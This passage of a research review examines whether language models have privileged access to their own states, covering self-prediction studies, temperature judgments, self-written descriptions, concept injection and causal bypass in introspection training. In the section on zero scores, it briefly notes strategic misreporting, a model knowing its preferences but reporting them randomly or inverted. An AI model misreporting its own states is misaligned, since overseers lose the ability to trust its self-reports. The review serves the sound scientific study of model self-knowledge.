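### Positive results with distant reference models

*Me, Myself, and π* used 11 models as references for one another on four tasks. The models predicted their own words, predicted their own judgments on ethical dilemmas, identified which of several paraphrased questions had produced a given answer, and wrote clues to a secret word for a fresh copy of themselves to guess. Almost every model scored above 90% on the guessing task, which leaves little room for differences. The paper reports a self-advantage averaged over all four tasks (p = .021).

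The pool included three OpenAI models and three of Google's Gemini Flash models, but the comparison averaged over all the other models, whether or not they were related to the target. The researchers also chose tasks on which the models' answers differed. This gives a model something specific to itself to predict, but it also makes the other models worse references, because they can't use their own answers as a stand-in for the target's. The raw self-advantage could therefore come from either self-access or ordinary similarity. A regression on individual pairs of models, controlling for the similarity of their answers, could help separate the two.

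The same paper reports that GPT-5.2 could predict, without reasoning, what it would decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to those later decisions than its immediate judgments were. But this compares GPT-5.2 with itself, and another model that knew only how reasoning tends to change a first judgment might have predicted the change just as well.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested explanations instead of predictions. A target model answers a question, such as whether an employee is likely to quit, and explains its answer. Other models, the predictors, then guess what the target will say about a similar employee who differs in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

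score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the score is 9.55/27.5, or about 35%. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, and explanations helped for every model. They then replaced the target's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. For the three best models of each family, the average scores were:

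| Target's family | Target's own explanation | Explanation from another family | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

All five differences are significant, but explanations from other families gave 88% to 95% as much benefit as the target's own. Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning that most of these models write out before answering, which an outsider could also read. That can't explain the advantage for the Gemma models, which don't write out reasoning first. Their advantage was the smallest, at 1.7 points, and it fell to 0.8 when the researchers included the weaker Gemma models.

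The researchers deliberately kept the references distant by excluding every explainer from the target's own family. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit, but GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized how recently the employee had started, while Claude's emphasized low pay and a junior position. When the researchers changed the employee's education and length of service, the two models disagreed. Claude's explanation had misled the predictors about GPT-5.2, though it may have described Claude fairly. A model from GPT-5.2's own family that weighed the same factors could have written a helpful explanation without any access to GPT-5.2's processing.

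The study tested six sizes of Qwen 3, so a closer comparison would be easy. If the 14-billion-parameter model's explanations helped predict the 32-billion-parameter model's behaviour as well as the larger model's own explanations do, there would be no sign of a same-model effect.

### Judging one's own temperature

Song and colleagues applied the comparison to four closed models in a later paper with Harvey Lederman: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were responding to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who had asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. Comşa and Shanahan counted a correct judgment as a minimal form of introspection. But the randomness of the wording gives any reader a clue to the temperature, including a reader that isn't the model that wrote the sentence.

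In the first experiment, the models wrote sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) in a factual, crazy or unspecified style, at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. All four nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was, so they seemed to be judging the style of the text.

The second experiment used only sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or lower, or 1.5 or higher. The models judged the temperature right after writing a sentence, when shown a sentence of their own without being told whose it was, and when shown another model's sentence. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and they judged their own temperature no better than that of other models. The team counts a model's judgement of itself as introspection only if it is more reliable than an outsider's inference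 using the same amount of computation, and concluded that there was no evidence of introspection.

Temperature is an unusual thing to ask a model about because it normally takes effect only after the model has computed its probabilities, so the model never receives the setting as an input. A model with access to its own probabilities would still have an advantage, because it could detect that a sentence contained several words it had given a low probability. The four models apparently didn't do this. But their accuracy was at chance throughout, so the result fits the pattern of uninformative reports, which can't distinguish a lack of access from an inability to do the task. The reference models, two from each of two developers, were similar enough to share general knowledge but far from identical.

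### Descriptions by the model and by an observer

*The Quine Test* (Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman, 2026) examined whether a model's description of itself could lead another model to make the same choices. Ten models each made 110 choices between two options, such as whether to use a memorable rounded figure or the exact one in a headline. The researchers scored the agreement between two sets of choices from 0 to 1. Agreement averaged .979 between a model and a fresh copy of itself, and about .89 between different models. When a model read a 500-word self-description by another model, its agreement with that other model fell slightly, from .892 to .875.

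The readers could follow instructions. When the researchers listed the author's answers in the prompt, agreement rose to between .955 and .960. The researchers also gave a model a written set of preferences to adopt and then had it describe itself. Its description raised another model's agreement with those preferences by .185, almost as much as the original instructions did (.198).

To find out whether self-written descriptions contain anything that an observer's lack, the researchers had three models read descriptions of themselves:

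| Writer | Basis of the description | Agreement with the described model's original choices |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Introspection | .904 |
| Another model | Its choices on 90 other questions | .771 |
| The model itself | Its choices on the same 90 questions | .781 |
| Another model | Its choices on more stable questions | .846 |
| The model itself | Its choices on the same stable questions | .852 |

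In the first two rows, the two writers had different information and instructions, so the results are not clear evidence of privileged self-access. When the information and instructions were the same, the difference was only .01 for the 90 questions and .006 for the stable ones, and neither was significant. For three other models, including GPT-5.2, self-written descriptions did slightly worse than observers' descriptions (.829 versus .834).

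This comparison has a weakness as a test of self-access, because Babu and colleagues did not tell the models writing the descriptions that the recorded choices were their own. A model that treated the choices as another system's had no reason to use any information it had about itself. The .904 doesn't show accurate introspection either. With no description, a model agrees with itself at .979, so even its own description moved it away from its usual choices. Across all ten models, agreement was higher with unrelated prose of the same length (.943 to .954) than with a model's own description (.918). A high score may therefore mean only that the text had little effect on the model's choices.

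Hermes 3 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, which share a base model, were more closely related than the other pairs and agreed at .915 before reading anything. Reading each other's self-descriptions lowered their agreement by .031 and .042, compared with an average of .016 for the other pairs. The closer relationship made the two models more alike from the start but didn't make the descriptions more useful.

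### Closer references and the cost of sampling

Researchers could find closer references for closed models than these studies used. Blandfort and Pawar ran some models with and without reasoning but did not use one setting as a reference for the other. The two settings share all their parameters, so they have nearly the same knowledge, but they behave somewhat differently. A researcher could use a double difference to check whether each setting's predictions fit its own behaviour better than the other's. Successive versions of a closed model are another option, as are fine-tuned copies if the developer allows fine-tuning.

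Sampling noise is a much bigger problem with closer references. Suppose two models' true rates correlate at .95 and have the 15-point spread from the earlier example. With 20 answers per situation, only about 8% of the variance in the difference between their measured rates would reflect differences in their true rates. Raising this to half would take about 220 answers per situation.

She would also need many more situations than Blandfort and Pawar, whose correlations are each based on between 7 and 33. If the predictions consisted of the target's own behaviour plus noise, and correlated with that behaviour at .27, the expected gap would be .27 × .05, or about .014. Even with perfectly measured rates, she would need about 2,200 situations for that gap to be twice its standard error.

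## What a positive or a zero score says about privileged self-access

A positive score means that a model's reports contain information about what sets it apart from a very similar model. Researchers disagree about how to define introspection, and whether this counts depends on the definition.

### Competing definitions

Binder and colleagues define introspection as access to facts about oneself that cannot be derived, by logic or induction, from one's training data alone. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer would not be introspecting if it had only learned that description in training.

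For introspection, Comşa and Shanahan require an accurate report of an internal state and a causal process that links the state to the report. They don't require the model to know anything an outsider couldn't, so they could count it as introspection when a model judged its own sampling temperature from the text it had just written.

Song and colleagues, in their paper with Lederman, object with an example. An experimenter takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She reads it and says that she has a fever. Her report is accurate, and her temperature caused it, but anyone in the room could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose instead that introspection is a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that a third party without special knowledge of the situation could use with the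 same amount of computation or less. The process doesn't have to be perfect. A model would qualify if it could read its sampling temperature from internal settings that an outsider could determine only with an analysis that takes a lot of computation.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four conditions in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*:

- *Accuracy*: the report is correct.
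- *Grounding*: the report depends on the state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- *Internality*: the state's influence doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers something about the state before putting it into words.

The fourth condition excludes cases where, for example, a researcher stimulates whatever makes a model say "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation makes "love" the next word. The answer is accurate and the state caused it, but the model recognized nothing about its state before saying the word. Lindsey finds the definition based on cost more compelling than the two earlier ones, and acknowledges having only indirect evidence that any model meets the fourth condition.

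### What the score tests

The score doesn't exactly match any of these definitions, but it comes closest to Binder and colleagues' when the reference is a seed variant. The content of the training text can't cause a difference between two variants trained on the same text in different orders, so a report that captures the difference contains information that no one could derive from the text.

The score also measures accuracy, and the design guarantees internality because the researcher reads the answer before the model has written anything. But the score doesn't test grounding, since reports and probabilities can correlate when something else influences both.

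A string probability is a fact about what the model would do, and not obviously a state it is in. The researcher measures the direct preference in one run of the model and asks about it in another. Lindsey prefers to call knowledge of the form "in situation X, I would respond with Y" *self-modeling* or self-knowledge, and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. By that definition, a large same-model effect could still be evidence of self-modeling alone.

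The distinction is less sharp for string probabilities than for most behavior. As a model processes the two sentences quoted in the question, it also computes a probability for each next token. These probabilities are closely related to the ones the researcher measures, though they can differ because the surrounding text differs. A model that used them to answer would be drawing on its own state at the time.

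One of Lindsey's experiments suggests that some models do something similar. The experimenter showed Claude models a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and replaced the answer with a random word such as "bread". When the experimenter asked whether they had meant to say "bread", the models usually called it an accident. They did so less often if the experimenter had added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence. Adding the pattern for an unrelated word had less effect, and adding the "bread" pattern after the answer had no similar effect. The models seemed to compare the word with what they had earlier been about to say, instead of rereading the sentence to judge how likely the word was. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

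This is the closest anyone has come to showing that a model uses its own next-word predictions. These models still might not get a positive score, because a seed variant would have made nearly the same predictions.

### A positive score from a quirk of memory

Suppose that two seed variants complete 1,000 sentences about the birthplaces of little-known painters, with "Ghent" and "Antwerp" as the candidate words. The variants read the same sources in different orders and ended up remembering 200 of the birthplaces differently. A researcher asks each variant which word it is more likely to produce. Each one treats this as a question about the painter and names the city it remembers 90% of the time. These would be the results for either variant:

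| | Sentences | Answers that match its own preference | Answers that match the other variant's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both variants favor the same city | 800 | 720 | 720 |
| They favor different cities | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 740 |

Each variant's answers fit its own preferences 16 percentage points better than they fit the other variant's. Since the gap is the same for both variants, the double difference is also 16 points. But the gap comes from a quirk of memory that shaped both what each variant would write and its stored information about the painter. Neither variant used its probabilities to answer.

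A researcher can check for this by also asking where each painter was born. If the score is just as high for that question, the question about the model adds no evidence of self-access. Song and colleagues' prompts would allow this comparison, because some ask about English and others about the model. Using random words removes facts like birthplaces but doesn't completely solve the problem, because one variant may have formed a slightly stronger association between "despite" and "stark", which could affect both its probabilities and its judgment of which word fits better.

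Some philosophers wouldn't call the painter result a false positive. Singh and colleagues point to Alex Byrne's view that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. On this view, a model that answers a question about itself by thinking about the painter is using a normal way to gain self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues criticize a stronger claim, that language models have a dedicated capacity to inspect their own hidden states.

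### Why privileged access may not be enough

Self-simulation can also produce a positive score. A model might internally start to write the sentence, arrive at "Ghent" and give that as its answer. Its report would then be very accurate and specific to it. Singh and colleagues accept that this involves privileged access, but they regard such access as necessary but not sufficient for introspection. They also require *second-order computation*, in which the report comes from a representation that is itself about one of the model's representations, and self-simulation doesn't require such a representation.

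They compare this with sentiment analysis. A model uses its hidden states to label a movie review as positive, but nobody concludes that it is introspecting on them. Similarly, an ordinary computer program uses the values in its memory, while a *reflective* program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. The question is whether language models do anything like what a reflective program does.

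The accuracy of a model's reports can't show whether the model represents its own states. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a model's activations passes a threshold. The rule could be right nearly every time without representing anything about the model's states. The same problem applies to any score computed from the accuracy of reports, however similar the reference model is. Distinguishing such a rule from a model that represents its own states would take evidence about the mechanism behind the reports.

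Singh and colleagues admit they have no direct test for second-order computation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. Until someone develops such a test, their condition mainly limits what researchers can conclude from a positive result.

### A zero score despite direct access

The score measures what is distinctive in a model's report, not how the model produced it, so a model might score near zero even when it reads its own internal state, if its seed variant shares that state. Similarly, if twin sisters ate the same meals at the same times for a week and each recorded her hunger every hour, each sister's notes would fit the other's hunger about as well as her own. Their score would be near zero, although both felt their hunger directly.

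A model could also have access but misreport what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, lists strategic misreporting among the ways self-reports can fail. A model that knew its preferences but answered at random would score zero. If a model always reported the opposite of its preferences, its reports would have a correlation of −1 with its own preferences and, given a variant whose similarity to it was .98, −.98 with the variant's. Its score would be −.02, which would be evidence of access.

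### How much the outsider knows

A zero score against a seed variant also doesn't show that a model fails the definition based on cost. That definition compares the model with a third party who has no special knowledge, but a seed variant has a great deal of special knowledge because it shares nearly all of the model's training.

Suppose a model's reports correlate at .25 with its own probabilities. A seed variant's reports also correlate at .25 with the model's probabilities, and the best guesses an ordinary outsider can make with the same amount of computation correlate at .15. The model does no better than its variant, but it meets the definition because it does better than the ordinary outsider. The comparison with the variant is still useful, because it shows that the model's advantage over the outsider could come entirely from knowledge it shares with the variant.

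What counts as privileged depends on what the outsider may use. Here are four possible outsiders who want to know how strongly a model prefers "are" to "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", with the invented probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03 from before:

| Outsider | What she can use | What she can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | The question put to the model | What anyone would guess from knowing English |
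| User | Repeated samples of how the model continues the phrase | About 30 continuations with "are" and 3 with "is" in every 100 |
| Owner of a seed variant | The variant's probabilities | A very good estimate |
| Owner of the model | The model's own probabilities | The exact preference |

*In-Context Neurofeedback* defines *strict privileged access* as access to something encoded in a model's internal states that an observer who knows only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover. Such an observer probably could not reliably recover a model's preference between two words after a string of gibberish, so the preference would meet that part of the definition. By contrast, Song and colleagues allow the third party to prompt the model, as the user does.

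A report about string probabilities can never qualify as privileged self-access if the outsider may be the model's owner, because the owner can process each sentence once and read its exact probability. This takes less computation than asking the model about both sentences in two orders. The definition is useful here only if being able to read the probabilities counts as special knowledge.

Self-simulation raises a similar problem. Anyone who can prompt one of Binder and colleagues' models could give it the unfinished sentence and read the response, which takes no more computation than asking it to predict that response. Under a literal reading of the definition, then, the models' success was not introspection. Song and colleagues still cite this success as evidence of privileged self-access, which makes sense only if the third party is not allowed to run that model on that sentence.

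### Whether a matched report is still useful

Song and colleagues insist on an advantage over outsiders for a practical reason. Researchers hope introspection would let them learn about a model's honesty or confidence without relying on an external evaluator. If an outsider can do as well by the same method, asking the model is no different in practice from using an external evaluator.

This is a good argument when the evaluator exists, because a developer with several seed variants gains little from a report that any of them could have given. But most users have no variant of the model, so a report as good as a variant's could be the best information available to them. Barez and colleagues consider accessibility the main practical advantage of self-explanation, because anyone can ask a follow-up question in an ordinary chat.

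How the model produces its report also matters when the model changes. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model and accidentally makes it overconfident. Reports that depend on the model's actual state should change to match. Reports based on general knowledge about language models may stay the same, and so may the guesses of an outsider who relies on an old seed variant. The two kinds of report might have been equally accurate before the change, so to tell them apart, the researcher has to change the model's state and check whether the report changes too.

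### Altering a state during a single run

Changing a model's state for one run avoids the main difficulty with seed variants. The reference is the same model without the change, so it has the same parameters and knowledge, and the researcher decides how much its state differs.

In *concept injection*, a researcher first records a model's internal activity as it is about to answer "Tell me about bread", and subtracts its average activity for many other words. The result is a list of numbers, or *vector*, that stands for bread. In a new conversation, she tells the model that she may inject a thought and asks whether it detects one. Meanwhile, she adds the vector to the activity at one layer of the model. The model cannot tell from the text whether she has done this.

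Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model said it noticed an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. The injections didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

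These reports were grounded in the sense that they changed when the state changed, and no seed variant could have had information about the injection. Such a test can therefore detect access that the score would miss. The test is also very artificial, since models never encounter injected vectors in training.

### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment with two large open models and 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B noticed up to 53.9% of the injections and Llama 3.1 405B up to 31.7%, counting only coherent responses. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of cases, and Llama in at most 12.9%. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" about three quarters of the time.

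Three further experiments suggest that noticing and naming are separate abilities:

- The researchers put the injected word into the model's earlier reply, so that it answered "Bread." instead of "Ok." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of noticing by up to 11.4.
- They stopped the injection just before Qwen answered. It noticed about as often as before, but with injections in the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
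- They looked at when Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words, depending on the layer.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. The continuing injection then pushes them toward the right word. This limits what we can infer from concept injection about string probabilities. To earn a positive score, a model has to report which of two strings it prefers, and preferably how strongly, but a signal that something is unusual contains neither piece of information.

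The same study also found that, at many layers, an injected model was as likely to say that *another* model had received a thought as to say so about itself. At one of the better combinations of layer and injection strength, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected injections into itself more often than it gave either of these answers, so some effect remained, but the raw detection rate overstates it.

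Singh and colleagues asked whether models can tell an altered state from an unusual prompt. They added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B detected real injections with few false alarms on normal trials, much as Claude had, but they often classified the obsessive prompts as injections too. When the researchers offered a separate answer for a manipulated prompt, Llama did little better than chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Both models may simply have been responding to anything unusual.

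This is a fair objection to the claim that the models recognize interventions as such, but a weaker one to self-access in general, because an unusual prompt also puts a model into an unusual state. A person can notice that she is dizzy without knowing whether illness or a carousel ride caused it.

### When the altered state is easy to read

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, used a task that a model can't solve just by tending to say "yes". The model reads nine short numbered sentences while the researchers add a vector to its activity on one of them, and it has to say which. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model chose correctly 89.6% of the time when the researchers added a strong vector at the first layer, but only 37.7% when they added one six layers later.

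They also trained a linear classifier to identify the sentence from the model's activity at the point where it was about to answer:

| Stage of training | Classifier | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before training, when the model's parameters were random, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time. The alteration therefore leaves a trace that is very easy to detect, and training teaches the model to use it. Rubin and colleagues conclude that success on this task does not necessarily imply a broader ability to inspect internal computation. They also caution that the model may not be using the same trace as the classifier, and that they chose the setting after seeing results for other settings.

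OLMo 3's result suggests that base models can report on their internal states if the task is easy enough, so a zero score was apparently not inevitable for the OLMo-2 seed variants, which are also base models. Lindsey's results alone would have suggested that it was, because none of the base models tested could both detect and name injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms.

A classifier could also help explain a zero score. A researcher could train one to predict a model's direct preference from its internal activity just before it answers, then compare how well the predictions fit the model and a seed variant. If the classifier captured what was specific to the model but the model's reports did not, the information would be present but unused in the reports. If neither captured it, the information may not have reached the point where the model answers, or may be in a form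 that a simple classifier can't detect.

### Accurate reports that ignore the state

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to report the activity of single neurons and other simple internal signals. The reports were very accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers changed a signal's value while the model was running, reports on late-layer signals did no better than chance, except at the last token of the text. The models had learned to infer the signal's usual value from correlated information, which the researchers call *causal bypass*.

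A comparison with another model would probably not have revealed this. The other information was inside the target model and could be as specific to that model as the neuron was, so the reports could have received a positive score without depending on the state they described. This is the same problem as in the painter example, shown in real models.

Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the models on altered values. The reports then followed the alterations much more closely and remained about as accurate on ordinary text. They also held up better on unfamiliar material, such as text in Bengali. This supports the idea that a report's origin matters in practice, even when two reports look equally good at first. Tang and colleagues also require a model to report both altered and ordinary values well, because a model that succeeds only on altered values may only be detecting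 anomalies.

### Asking a model to change its own state

*In-Context Neurofeedback* tests whether a model can alter its own internal state, rather than whether it can report a state that researchers have altered. In human neurofeedback, people watch a circle on a screen grow or shrink with their brain activity and learn to make it larger without knowing what it measures. Here, a model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and try to raise a score. A classifier computed the score from the model's activity, for instance from how positive its representation of the sentence was. The text stayed the same and didn't reveal what the score measured, so an observer who saw only the conversation couldn't work out what the model had to change.

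The researchers rewarded positive representations in some sessions and negative ones in others, and gave random scores in the rest. With sentences from movie reviews, the representations became more positive in all three cases, so the trend wasn't due to the models following the score. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some differences were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

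The study found no reliable control under its strict definition of privileged access. This result is weaker evidence about reporting, since a model might be able to read a state that it can't change, just as people can tell how hungry they are but can't decide to be less hungry.

### Changing a string preference

Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favorable conditions, but not universal or reliable. They recommend checking self-reports against interventions. If a model's answer depended on some piece of information, according to its self-report, then changing that information should change the answer.

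Nobody has yet done this for string probabilities, but the necessary methods exist. For each pair of strings, a researcher could add the same random vector to the model's activations both when measuring its direct preference and when asking it to report that preference. The unaltered model would be the reference. If the vectors lowered the similarity between the altered and unaltered preferences to .50, perfect reports would produce a gap of .50, compared with the .02 possible between close seed variants. Having the model answer "1" or "2" would help, because a vector that makes "crusader" more likely has no particular connection with either number.

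A positive result would rule out shared knowledge as the explanation, since the two versions of the model have exactly the same knowledge, but it would not rule out a common cause. The vector might make "crusader" seem better as well as more likely, and answers based only on which word seemed better would then look like evidence that the model has access to its own altered probabilities. The researcher would still need pairs in which the better word isn't the more likely one.
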